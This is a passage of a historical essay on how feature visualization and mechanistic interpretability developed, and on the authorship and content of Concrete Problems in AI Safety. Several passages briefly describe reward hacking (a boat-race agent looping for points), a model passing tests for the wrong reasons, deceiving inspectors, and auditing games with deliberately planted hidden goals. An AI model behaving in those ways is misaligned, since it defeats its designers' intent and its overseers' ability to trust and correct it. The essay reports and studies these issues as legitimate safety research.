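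Collecting the photographs that activate a later unit most, as researchers already did, can be misleading. If they all show dogs on grass, the unit might be responding to the dogs or to the grass. Feature visualization gets around this by building an image from scratch. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights, and feature visualization does the reverse. It starts with random noise, x, and measures the unit's activation, a(x). It then calculates how much a slight increase in each pixel would raise the activation, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that helps:

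new x = x + η × ∇a(x).

Here ∇a(x) is the list of those effects, one per pixel, and η sets the step size. After many repetitions, the noise turns into an image that activates the unit very strongly.

Suppose a unit receives two neighbouring pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and its activation is (x₁ − x₂)². This is a crude edge detector, since the activation is high when one pixel is bright and the other dark. The noise starts at 0.5 and 0.4, so the activation is 0.01. Raising x₁ increases the activation at a rate of 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2, and raising x₂ lowers it at the same rate. If the step size η is 0.5, the first step moves the pixels to 0.6 and 0.3, and the second moves them to 0.9 and 0. The third takes them to their limits, 1 and 0, where the activation is 1.

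The resulting edge is starker than almost any in a photograph. Olah gave a similar explanation for the lurid colours in real feature visualizations, saying that many units respond to any difference in colour across a line, so the image that activates them most has an extreme difference. A weakness of the method is that a single run finds only one of the two patterns this unit responds to. If the noise had started at 0.4 and 0.5, the same procedure would have put the bright pixel on the other side.

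Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal proposed this kind of optimization in 2009 and tried it on small networks. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, at New York University, took a different approach. They ran a unit's activation backwards through the network to show which patterns in a particular photograph had produced it, and used what they saw to redesign the early layers of a leading classifier, which made it more accurate. The same year Karen Simonyan and two colleagues at Oxford applied optimization to the labels of a large classifier. They looked for the image that maximized

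S(x) − λ × ‖x‖²,

where S(x) is the score for a label such as "goose" and the second term penalizes extreme pixel values. Their paper also introduced a simple kind of saliency map, which highlights the pixels in a photograph that most affect the score.

Some of these researchers also helped discover adversarial examples. Erhan and Fergus co-wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks* with Szegedy, which helps explain why that paper covered interpretability as well as robustness. Feature visualization also uses nearly the same mathematics as an adversarial attack, but it starts from noise and doesn't need to keep the changes small. If classifier research was a separate lineage, some of the same people founded its robustness and interpretability work.

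Feature visualization became famous through DeepDream, which Google researchers published in 2015. Alexander Mordvintsev had discovered that optimizing an image to activate a whole layer of a network filled the image with swirling animals and eyes. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah recalled dropping all his other projects after hearing Mordvintsev speak about it. He found that the method also worked on single labels and could expose mistakes. When the researchers optimized an image for "barbell", the barbells had arms attached, because the network recognized a barbell partly by the person lifting it.

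Olah later felt that they had not understood what they had found, and compared DeepDream to a distorted piece of glass held up before the invention of the microscope. Turning it into a scientific tool took about two more years. In "Feature Visualization" (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert explained that simple optimization tends to produce high-frequency noise that activates the unit but resembles nothing in a photograph, much like an adversarial example. They reduced this noise by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly between steps, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up.

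Olah believes the main advantage of feature visualization is that it separates correlation from causation, since everything in the final image is there because it raised the unit's activation. This is true of the artificial image, but people mostly want to know what activates the unit in ordinary pictures. In 2020, Judy Borowski and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict which of two photographs would activate a unit more. People who had seen feature visualizations were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had instead seen photographs that strongly activated the unit were right 92% of the time. Feature visualizations are therefore informative, but they may work better alongside the older method of showing photographs than as a replacement for it.

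### A circuit for detecting dog heads

Once researchers think they know what the units represent, they can try to read the weights between them. In "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020), Olah and colleagues at OpenAI called what units represent "features" and a group of connected features, together with the weights between them, a "circuit". Olah told 80,000 Hours that units are like the variables in a computer program and weights are like its instructions. A reader has to know what the variables store to follow the instructions.

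One of his favourite circuits is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google that had to learn many dog breeds. The network has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. Over several layers, each pathway builds a better detector for heads facing its way, and at each step it inhibits the other pathway through negative weights. A later unit combines the two and responds to a dog's head facing either way.

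The purpose of the inhibition is easier to see with numbers (these are invented). Suppose a picture of a dog facing left produces 0.9 units of evidence for a left-facing head and 0.3 for a right-facing one, since some patches of fur fit both. Each pathway subtracts 0.8 times the other's evidence and passes on zero if the result is negative:

left = 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.66

right = 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.42, which becomes 0.

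The combined unit adds these and gets 0.66, as it would for a mirror image of the same dog. Suppose a jumble of fur and snouts produces 0.6 units of evidence for each direction. Each pathway then passes on 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.12, so the combined unit gets 0.24. A detector that simply added up the original evidence would get 1.2 for both pictures and could not tell the dog from the jumble. The circuit therefore in effect encodes the fact that a dog's head faces one way or the other.

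It's easy to come up with a plausible explanation of a few weights, so Olah's group wanted stricter tests. The strictest was to write a circuit's weights by hand and replace the network's learned weights with them. Olah told 80,000 Hours that they had managed this for some parts of a network. They also found many of the same features and circuits in networks with different designs and training data, which suggested that the findings weren't quirks of one model.

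The main difficulty was size. In 2021 the largest circuit Olah and his colleagues had examined carefully had about 50,000 weights, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Another problem was that some units respond to several unrelated things, such as cars and cat faces, so you can know one thing that activates a unit without knowing everything it does. Olah considered himself optimistic about overcoming these problems, but said this might only mean he was more than 50% confident, and that he was probably biased because he led the work.

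The method does not depend on whether the network is a classifier or an agent. Classifiers were a convenient place to start because people can see at a glance what an image contains. Olah expected systems that plan ahead, such as the Go program AlphaGo, to be very different to study but not necessarily harder.

### How Olah entered the field

Olah has no degree. He told 80,000 Hours that he left university to support an acquaintance whom the police had wrongly accused of making bombs. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which funded people under 20 to pursue ambitious projects. He received $100,000 and spent about a year working on 3D printers.

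Several things then led Olah to machine learning. Michael Nielsen, a physicist he knew in Toronto, was writing a textbook on neural networks and ran a seminar to practise the material. Olah's main collaborator on 3D printing dropped out. He also became obsessed with the fact that neural networks could do things nobody knew how to program a computer to do, and nobody knew how they did them. Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Bengio accepted him for a doctorate, but Olah went to Google Brain instead, where the engineer Jeff Dean took him on as an intern. The internship lasted two years.

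His training therefore looks quite separate from agent-focused alignment. His teachers were a physicist and the engineers at Google Brain, which then had about 30 people, and few people anywhere were working on his question. But he had early contacts outside machine learning. Around 2012 or 2013 he was friends with Dario Amodei, then a graduate student, who gave a large part of his stipend to the charity evaluator GiveWell. Through Amodei he had dinner with Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, and pitched his plans for 3D printers. Karnofsky said the plans didn't seem valuable but would be a good way to develop skills. Amodei went on to lead safety research at OpenAI and then run Anthropic, and Karnofsky to run Open Philanthropy.

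When the interviewer asked whether Karnofsky had suggested machine learning to him, Olah said no, and that he had become excited about it separately. Karnofsky would also have been an unlikely source of the agent framing. In 2012 he published a long criticism of MIRI, objecting, among other things, that it neglected the difference between agents and "tool" AI, which gives people information and leaves the decisions to them.

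Olah's funding is also weak evidence of a link to agent-focused alignment. Peter Thiel, who funded his fellowship, was an important early donor to MIRI, but the fellowship supported almost any ambitious project, and Olah used the first half of it to design things like a printable vacuum cleaner.

Olah didn't say in either interview when he became interested in AI safety. He was interested by June 2016 at the latest, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a year after DeepDream. His interest may well have begun earlier, because he remembered trying to talk about effective altruism with colleagues at Google Brain, who were confused by it, and many effective altruists were already worried about advanced AI. I found no firm evidence that this worry led him to interpretability, and by his own account curiosity first drew him to it.

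In 2021 he told 80,000 Hours that he wanted to understand neural networks both for safety reasons and because their abilities were such a strange fact about the world. Two years earlier he had told alignment researchers that he was probably motivated more by aesthetics than by optimism. His interest in safety was less theoretical than that of the agent-focused group. He had no confident view of what the problem was, and thought that people who theorized about it in advance could easily go astray. He worried most about failures nobody had thought to test for. A system might behave correctly in every test but for the wrong reasons, for instance because it was trying to get reward from people rather than help them.

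That last worry would be familiar to anyone who had read about the treacherous turn. Olah could have taken it from alignment writers by 2021, so it is weak evidence of what he thought in 2013. The same is true of most of what he said in these interviews, which he gave after he had left OpenAI for a company that works on AI safety. His memories of what he did and whom he met are probably more reliable than his later explanations of why he did it.

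### Distill and the "separate intellectual community"

Careers in machine learning depended largely on conference papers that set new benchmark records, and Olah's research, which carefully examined what was going on inside existing models, did not produce them. In 2017 Olah and others launched Distill, an online journal that published visualizations and clear explanations. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes it as an adapter between this style of research and the academic system. Distill looked enough like an ordinary journal for universities to count its articles, but it allowed interactive diagrams. "Feature Visualization" and "Zoom In" both appeared there.

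The journal also brought interpretability researchers together with those studying adversarial examples. In 2019 it published a series of responses to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, including Nakkiran's, with replies from the paper's authors. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the contributors had spent months on what were effectively public peer reviews.

Olah was less pleased with other results. He had assumed people avoided this kind of work because nobody rewarded it, but came to think that they avoided it because it was very hard, and that the few who did it had strong reasons of their own. Flexible institutions would have rewarded good work anyway, and traditional ones found Distill too strange. Critics also thought it was corrupt for Distill's editors to publish in their own journal. Olah explained that few people made interactive papers, and that most of those who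 did either ran Distill or knew someone who ran it. This overlap was embarrassing for a journal, but it is good evidence that a close-knit group existed.

Hubinger, an alignment researcher, wrote his post to explain Olah's ideas about safety to other alignment researchers. Olah replied in a comment that if the views seemed new to the alignment community, it would be more accurate to credit "a separate intellectual community loosely clustered around Distill" than him personally. He mentioned his colleagues on OpenAI's interpretability team, which was called Clarity, and friends at other institutions. He said Shan Carter and Nielsen had deeply influenced one of the central ideas, and Nick Cammarata had coined the term for it.

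The comment is strong evidence because Olah knew both communities, volunteered the distinction, and was writing in public, where others could dispute it. None of the three people he named was an agent theorist. Carter had made interactive graphics at *The New York Times* before he joined Google Brain, Nielsen was known for his work on quantum computing, and Cammarata worked with Olah on the circuits research.

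Still, Olah was trying to share credit, so he had reason to stress what he owed to others. He also didn't say that the community was separate in every respect. Most of the Clarity team worked at a company with a large safety team, and he pointed out that members of the group disagreed with him, especially about safety and strategy. This suggests that the group was held together by a way of studying and explaining models rather than by a shared view of the risks of AI.

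The group's favourite texts were also clearly different from MIRI's. In 2021, when 80,000 Hours asked whether people could understand a system much smarter than themselves, Olah cited a talk by the interface designer Bret Victor. The mathematician Richard Hamming had suggested that there might be thoughts our brains can't think, just as there are sounds dogs can hear and we can't. Victor replied that we already use instruments to turn sounds we can't hear into pictures we can see, and could build tools that do the same for thoughts. Olah said that the effective altruism community underrated this tradition of "tools for thought". He also drew on Thomas Kuhn's history of science and compared his work to anatomy and cell biology.

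### Microscopes and agents

Hubinger reported four ways in which Olah thought interpretability could make advanced AI safer. Olah considered the most important to be auditing systems before using them. Developers could inspect what a system had learned and, if they found something dangerous, discard the system and try again. Olah's team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to work out what had changed by inspecting the network, without looking at its mistakes. Hubinger added that auditing might not work on a system that was trying to deceive the inspectors.

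Olah also hoped that researchers would begin to design networks by understanding them, and rely less on trying many variations and keeping the best. By analogy, someone who had only seen people build bridges by piling up wood might see no reason to worry about a bigger bridge, but after watching an engineer analyse one properly, they would notice when the analysis was missing. Olah accepted that better understanding could also speed up the development of dangerous systems, but expected the benefits to be greater. He thought interpretability would greatly speed up development only if deliberate design worked better than automated trial and error, and in that case the field would also have moved to a safer way of working.

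A third use was to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. Olah and his co-authors had proposed this in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018). They warned that a model could learn to look right to the people inspecting it without being right.

The last idea, and the one most relevant to agent framings, was to build microscopes instead of agents. People would train a "microscope AI" to make predictions, study what it had learned, and then make decisions themselves. Olah explained it by comparing Google Translate, which gives you translations, with an imaginary interface to everything it has implicitly learned about language. In drug research, an agent might choose which compounds to test, order the experiments and act on the results. With a microscope, chemists would train a model to predict how compounds behave, look inside it for chemical regularities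 nobody had noticed, and then decide for themselves what to test.

According to Hubinger, Olah thought the AI safety community had accepted that people would have to build agents, even though it believed agents were dangerous. Hubinger added that agents looked like the default mainly because many people who thought about advanced AI saw them as the shortest path to it. The one notable exception he knew of was Eric Drexler's proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of services. Olah's view is useful evidence for the claim that thinking in terms of agents shaped the core community's direction, since he was describing people he knew and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. However, it is one person's impression, reported secondhand.

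Olah mostly agreed with the main objection, made in Gwern Branwen's essay "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", that agents will outperform systems that only inform people. The chemists using a microscope would have to stop and think before ordering the next experiment, while a rival's agent could order it sooner. Olah therefore thought that microscopes would probably not be competitive, and put most of his hopes in the other three uses. Microscopes might still be viable if machine learning as a whole changed direction, or if one group of developers was so far ahead that it could accept being slower. In 2021 he told 80,000 Hours that microscope AI was harder to achieve and probably less competitive, but that he found it beautiful.

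Three of the four uses apply to agents as well as to classifiers, and Olah expected agents to be built, which weakens the case for treating his group as a rival programme to agent-focused alignment. He disagreed with alignment researchers mostly about whether anyone could understand a large network. He imagined translating a network into readable code that would be faithful to the original, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. He thought that networks would become easier to understand as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer. His evidence was that he found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier. He guessed that networks would become harder to understand again once they surpassed human ability and their concepts became alien.

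Hubinger warned readers that the account was his interpretation, though he had gone back and forth with Olah many times while writing it. Olah called it "a pretty accurate description of my present views", so the post is good evidence of what he believed in 2019. It is weaker evidence of how Olah himself described the work, because Hubinger linked it to "informed oversight" and "relaxed adversarial training", terms from alignment research that Olah's group may not have had in mind.

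### Contact with alignment researchers

Olah was already in regular contact with alignment researchers when he called his community separate. He had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and advised Open Philanthropy on machine learning. His group had also begun to take ideas from agent-focused work. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" calls learning from human feedback "very promising" in the passage on feedback that Hubinger quotes. Christiano, Leike and colleagues had used that approach to train RL agents the year before.

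The discussion under Hubinger's post shows contact in both directions. Olah joined the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, to answer questions there. He said the usual response to his work was that progress on vision models wouldn't carry over to models that were much larger, used language, planned ahead or were trained with reinforcement learning. He thought this was a reasonable worry, but pointed out that in 2013 many people had believed vision models were impossible to understand.

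One reader asked whether Olah was assuming that RL agents were more dangerous than other models. The reader argued that a trained RL agent could be inspected without letting it act, so it might serve as a microscope just as well. Olah replied that RL agents had "a much wider range of accident concerns". He therefore accepted much of the agent theorists' reasoning about danger, and concluded that people should look for something other than agents to build. Others wondered whether even training a very capable model to make predictions was safe.

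One reader of the post called Olah's approach novel and said they probably wouldn't have come across it otherwise. Another thought the community underrated it. By then DeepDream was four years old and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was three, so at least some alignment researchers had paid little attention to the group, even though Olah had been in touch with others for years.

The evidence fits the view that feature visualization developed separately from agent-focused alignment, and that one leading researcher belonged to both communities from 2016 at the latest. Erhan, Zeiler, Fergus and Simonyan had worked out the basic techniques by 2013, and nobody has suggested that any of them was thinking about utility maximizers.

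### The second wave

In 2019 Olah hoped to recruit neuroscientists, systems biologists, and machine learning researchers who wanted to do more traditional science. The neuroscientists and biologists were used to tracing pathways through complicated systems, and Hubinger reports that Olah thought they would find easy experiments and plenty of undiscovered results. Most of the new recruits seem to have come from outside these three groups.

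Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace these developments through the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability". Olah coined it around the time of "Zoom In" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability research on images. Researchers had recently begun to doubt saliency maps. In "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Gilmer from the adversarial-examples field, showed that some methods produced much the same map after the network's weights were scrambled, so those maps could reveal little about what the network had learned.

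Olah and several colleagues moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2021 and began studying language models instead of images. One of their first discoveries there was the induction head, a component that helps a language model continue patterns. Given the text "A B A B A", the induction head finds an earlier "A" and raises the probability of "B", which followed it. The circuits method had been new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that it wasn't new in language research. Language researchers had been studying the insides of neural networks since at least 2016, had held a popular annual workshop since 2018, and had already tried many of the same techniques.

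The newcomers mostly didn't know this. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe people who came from outside language research, or outside machine learning, often because they believed language models posed an existential risk that understanding them would reduce. Many entered through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that began in 2021. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and alignment forums, where established researchers rarely saw their work. Some of them argued against academic publication because it might help people build dangerous systems. Charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants. Established researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing their tools.

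As a result, the term acquired several meanings. It can refer to explaining a network through its causal mechanisms or, more loosely, to any study of a network's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people also used it for whatever a particular community produced, even when the methods were the same as everyone else's. Researchers outside that community later adopted the label, partly because students and funders liked it.

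Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older language tradition, whose work they think the newcomers overlooked, so they are not neutral. They also sort papers by whether the lead authors entered the field through the alignment community or language research, so their finding that there were two communities follows partly from how they sorted the papers. But they discussed the history with Olah and with Neel Nanda, a leading figure among the newcomers, and their main claims about where people published and who funded them are easy to check.

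The second wave of mechanistic interpretability researchers arrived after 2020 and took up methods that vision researchers had been developing since 2009. Someone who looked at the field in 2023 would find alignment forums, alignment funders and researchers who talked about catastrophe, and might wrongly conclude that it had grown out of alignment. The second wave would fail most of the six tests for a separate lineage, while the researchers who developed feature visualization before Olah would pass nearly all of them.

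Since then the group's work has become part of mainstream alignment research. Distill stopped publishing in 2021, and Carter later joined Olah at Anthropic, whose initial funding round was led by Jaan Tallinn, an investor who cares about AI safety. In 2022 Olah's team proposed that units respond to unrelated things because networks store more features than they have units, an idea that others later used to explain adversarial examples. In 2023 the team began separating the features in language models with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, and by 2025 it was tracing how features combine to produce a chatbot's answers. Hubinger also joined Anthropic, and in 2025 he and colleagues published a version of the auditing game for language models, in which three of four teams discovered a goal that the researchers had deliberately trained into a model. In January 2026 *MIT Technology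 Review* named mechanistic interpretability one of its ten breakthrough technologies for the year.

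## The 2016 paper Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016, six machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda on accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. The paper described five research problems and proposed experiments on each. One of its lead authors was an interpretability researcher, and another of the six had worked with MIRI. The paper connected the two lines of work, although very little of its content came from research on image classifiers.

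### The authors and their earlier contact with AI risk

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain wrote the paper with John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student at Stanford. Olah had come to neural networks out of curiosity about how they work. Four of the six were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, according to a post announcing the paper, also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Karnofsky 2016).

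Amodei trained as a physicist. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said that he had hoped to understand intelligence by studying the brain, and switched to AI when it began to work well. He helped lead the development of Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer, at the Chinese company Baidu, then moved to Google.

Amodei also knew MIRI's thinking firsthand. In October 2013 he, Steinhardt and Holden Karnofsky spent an afternoon or so arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, contains early versions of several ideas in the 2016 paper. Amodei asked whether an otherwise safe AI would become unsafe if it included a vision system, of the kind Google might build, that worked statistically and that nobody could understand from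 the inside. Yudkowsky was basically happy with this, provided the vision system only formed beliefs and did not choose policies. He argued that false beliefs conflict with reality, so a system can notice and correct them, but that a system has no comparable way to discover that its goals are wrong.

Amodei then suggested that an AI trained in a virtual world might badly misunderstand the real one, and Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound like "a very world-ending AI". Amodei agreed, since his point was that many potentially world-ending AIs might make this kind of mistake first and so never become a threat. Yudkowsky did worry about a closely related problem, which he called context change. A system that behaves well 10,000 times in simulation may behave badly in the real world, because the real case comes from a different distribution. But he applied the idea to goals, giving the example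 of an AI that makes people happy while that is its only way to make them smile, and later covers the world in smiley faces. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the meeting, Amodei and Steinhardt found this whole class of failures implausible.

Yudkowsky and Amodei also disagreed about how to interest academics. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to turn a problem into crisp mathematics and solve at least half of it before anyone else would take it up. Amodei said that a clear description in English and a good argument for caring would be enough. According to MIRI's notes (2014), Steinhardt said in January 2014 that he would motivate AI safety by pointing to poorly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous ones. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted something similar, but that some people weren't excited by it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is more or less the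 document Amodei and Steinhardt had wanted MIRI to write. It has almost no mathematics, and it defines accidents in terms of poor design.

Christiano was even closer to the agent tradition. At the time of the 2013 meeting, he was turning the results of a MIRI workshop on mathematical logic into a journal article, and he later wrote a blog about how to control AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, supported his work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

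Much less evidence is available about Schulman and Mané. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites one of his papers on the subject. Amodei told Wiblin that all six had "thought a little bit about this problem" before they decided to write together. That remark is equally consistent with their having read Bostrom and with their having worried about unreliable robots.

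### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its five problems by where in the design process something went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, which covers negative side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, which is the problem of scalable supervision (also called scalable oversight in the paper). Or the objective may be fine, but the system does harm because of how it learns or what it learns from, which covers safe exploration and robustness to distribution shift.

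An agent causes a side effect when it damages something its objective doesn't mention. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase that stands in the way. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing the agent for changing its surroundings, but a simple version of the penalty,

penalty = λ × d(current state, initial state),

where d measures how different two states are and λ sets the size of the penalty, would also give the robot a reason to undo changes that other people make. If someone put a mug on a desk, the robot would want to take it away again. A better comparison is with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But "nothing" is difficult to define too, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

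"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also considers penalizing an agent's influence, measured by empowerment. This is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that the agent's choice of actions could carry about the future state of the world. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, because it offers a choice between two actions. Someone in the room writing down everything the agent does would push the measure to its maximum, even though the agent has done no harm. These problems concern agents that act on the world, and they don't arise for a classifier that only outputs labels.

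Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can get its reward by closing its eyes. Amodei later gave Wiblin a real example from a computer game, in which an agent was supposed to win a boat race but scored points by hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and never finished. The examples again mostly involve agents, with some exceptions, such as a system for placing advertisements. It might show popular ads in larger type, which earns them more clicks and makes them seem even more popular. A predictor could fall into this loop without planning anything.

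"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also used adversarial examples, a discovery about image classifiers, as a reason to worry about agents. Amodei and colleagues reasoned that a sophisticated reward has to refer to concepts such as "the office is clean", and that a neural network will probably have to learn to recognize them. If an attacker can make a tiny change to an image that causes a network to classify it as an ostrich, an agent seeking reward might act as the attacker and find a change that causes the network to classify an office as clean.

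Scalable supervision could apply to agents or to ordinary predictors. A robot might have to throw away sweet wrappers and keep phones, and it can't ask everyone in the building about every object. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats this as a form of RL in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time, and suggests an experiment that reveals the reward in a random 10% of episodes. It also discusses ways to train ordinary predictors with little supervision, such as using the fact that sentences contain at least one noun on average to train a language system.

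Safe exploration, by contrast, is a problem only for agents. An RL system has to try actions without knowing their results, and some could be disastrous. For example, a cleaning robot shouldn't experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers already protected robot helicopters by programming them to climb whenever they came too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues doubted that this approach would work where nobody could list the dangers beforehand.

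The discussion of distribution shift is the part closest to classifier research, and most of it concerns systems that make predictions. The aim is that a model should often do well on unfamiliar inputs and should know when it is doing badly. One method the paper reviews, importance weighting, corrects for a known change in the mix of inputs. Let p₀(x) be how common an input is in training and p*(x) how common it is in use. Multiplying the error on each training example by

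p*(x) / p₀(x)

gives an estimate of the error rate to expect in use. Suppose a classifier trained on 90% summer photographs and 10% winter ones, and gets 2% of the summer photographs wrong and 20% of the winter ones. Its overall error rate is 3.8%. If the users' photographs will be half summer and half winter, the weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for summer and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for winter, and the expected error rate rises to 11%.

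Reweighting breaks down when the two mixes are very different. If training included no winter photographs, no weight could make up for it. The method also assumes that an input has the same chance of each label in both settings, which nobody can check without labels from the new one. Amodei and colleagues found this especially worrying for safety because the system could fail without anyone noticing. They were more hopeful about methods that make fewer assumptions, many of them from econometrics, and about estimating a model's error rate directly from unlabelled data, which Steinhardt was working on. As an experiment, they proposed building a speech recognizer that could detect when its output was uncertain on noisy or accented speech.

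"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the same cleaning robot to illustrate all five of its problems, though a speech recognizer or a photo classifier would have been a more natural example for the last one. In that example, the robot takes the harsh chemicals it used in a factory into an office, and tries to wash the office pets with soap.

The paper's use of a robot as its example suggests that machine-learning researchers also found it natural to think about safety in terms of agents. This fits the weaker of the two claims about steering, that a general picture of goal-pursuing agents shaped the field. It gives little support to the stronger claim, because nothing in the example requires a utility maximizer. A simpler explanation for the robot is that only an agent can illustrate all five problems, since a classifier doesn't explore.

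Amodei and colleagues wrote that they emphasized agents because RL was becoming more promising, agents and their environments were becoming more complex, and systems were becoming more autonomous. They thought systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech recognizers, had relatively little potential to cause harm. These reasons reflect the recent successes of deep RL as much as Bostrom's writing. But the paper treats agents as a greater concern than classifiers, even though its lead authors had built their reputations on speech recognition and on visualizing image networks.

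### What the reference list contains

The paper has 170 references, and how many of them come from writers on AI risk depends on what one counts. The narrowest count includes only the works that Amodei and colleagues cite in their paragraph on the "futurist community". There are 11 of these, or 6% of the list: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a chapter by Yudkowsky, four papers cited for the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's institute at Oxford), and five cited for MIRI.

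A wider count of 20 works, or 12%, adds theoretical papers about advanced agents that tamper with their rewards, rewrite themselves, need to be contained or resist shutdown. The broadest count, 26 works or 15%, also includes a 2015 open letter on AI research, informal writing on safety by Christiano and Steinhardt, and three papers by Stuart Russell and his collaborators, among them *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. All three counts leave out two critical responses to *Superintelligence*. Most of the 144 works outside the broadest count are from machine learning, statistics, control theory and econometrics.

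The AI-risk works are very unevenly spread. The table uses the broadest rule, and counts a work in every section that cites it.

| Problem | Setting | Works cited in its section | AI-risk works among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Agent | 12 | 4 |
| Reward hacking | Mostly agent | 26 | 9 |
| Scalable supervision | Either, mainly an RL agent | 10 | 0 |
| Safe exploration | Agent | 17 | 0 |
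| Distribution shift | Either, mainly a predictor | 63 | 0 |

Safe exploration shows that a problem about agents need not come from the AI-risk literature. Robotics and RL researchers had studied it for years, and Amodei and colleagues thought it was probably the most studied of the paper's five problems. It is a good starting point for arguing that RL experiments on safety could have arisen without Bostrom.

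The zero for scalable supervision is misleading, however, because this problem does have a source in alignment research. According to a footnote, the discussion of RL with partial rewards "draws heavily" on one of Christiano's blog essays, which was about how to control advanced AI but isn't in the numbered list. Reference counts also don't measure how much a work mattered. The 63 references on distribution shift are there partly to review a large field, and a reader could skip most of them and still follow the argument.

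Only eight of the 170 works that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites deal with adversarial examples, other images that fool networks, or ways to visualize what networks have learned. The 2013 and 2014 papers by Szegedy, Goodfellow and their colleagues appear under reward hacking. Two more appear in a list of work on security, alongside older research on attacking spam filters and similar systems. The other four, including the DeepDream post that Olah co-wrote, are cited in a single line on transparency, which the paper treats as a related topic outside its five problems.

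Olah co-led the agenda, so it is odd that it left out interpretability, his own subject. The authors may have been thinking about agents and not seen where interpretability fitted. Or they may have sorted problems by what goes wrong, and interpretability is a way of finding out what went wrong. The second explanation seems more likely, because they stressed the urgency of the related topics and expected them to overlap with the five problems.

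The acknowledgements show more contact between the two groups than the references do. They list Goodfellow, Ilya Sutskever and Wojciech Zaremba, who had all written on adversarial examples, as well as Jessica Taylor of MIRI and Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute. They also list Shane Legg, Victoria Krakovna and Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* the following year.

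### A translation or an agenda of its own

In an interview with the Future of Life Institute that August, Amodei said his interest in safety began with his own systems (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). A speech recognizer that was nearly as good as a person on clear American speech did terribly on accents and background noise. At Google he saw the aftermath of the company's photo software labelling Black people as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training photographs that mostly showed white people, and thought the software should have detected that its input was unfamiliar. As he became more interested in RL, he also came to think that systems which control physical things had more scope to go wrong.

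He then found that the machine-learning papers on these problems were scattered, often out of date and tied to particular applications. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but they wrote about machines far beyond any that existed. He wanted to work in the "middle space" between these two kinds of writing. A year later he told Wiblin more bluntly that he hadn't been happy with how the AI safety community put things. He said its talk of utility functions and incentives was very abstract, seemed to rest on a lot of hidden assumptions, and gave researchers little they could act on.

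Olah (2016) made the same complaint in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, a post on Google's research blog. He wrote that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that researchers needed to ground their concerns in real machine learning. He also said that the machine-learning community had already thought quite a bit about most of the five problems. The complaint is hard to dismiss as public relations. As a Google employee writing on a Google blog, Olah had an obvious reason to distance himself from stories about robots taking over, but Amodei said much the same to two audiences that took those stories seriously.

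One could therefore read the paper as restating worries about superintelligent agents in a form that machine-learning researchers can work on. Much of what Amodei said supports this reading. He told Conn that many of the longer-term risks were instances of the paper's problems, especially side effects and reward hacking, and that Bostrom's scenarios would result if an extremely powerful system had those problems. He described side effects, reward hacking and scalable supervision to Wiblin as problems of the classical AI-safety type. He said he wanted to connect short-term problems to long-term ones, so that researchers could begin with current systems and update their methods as the systems became more powerful.

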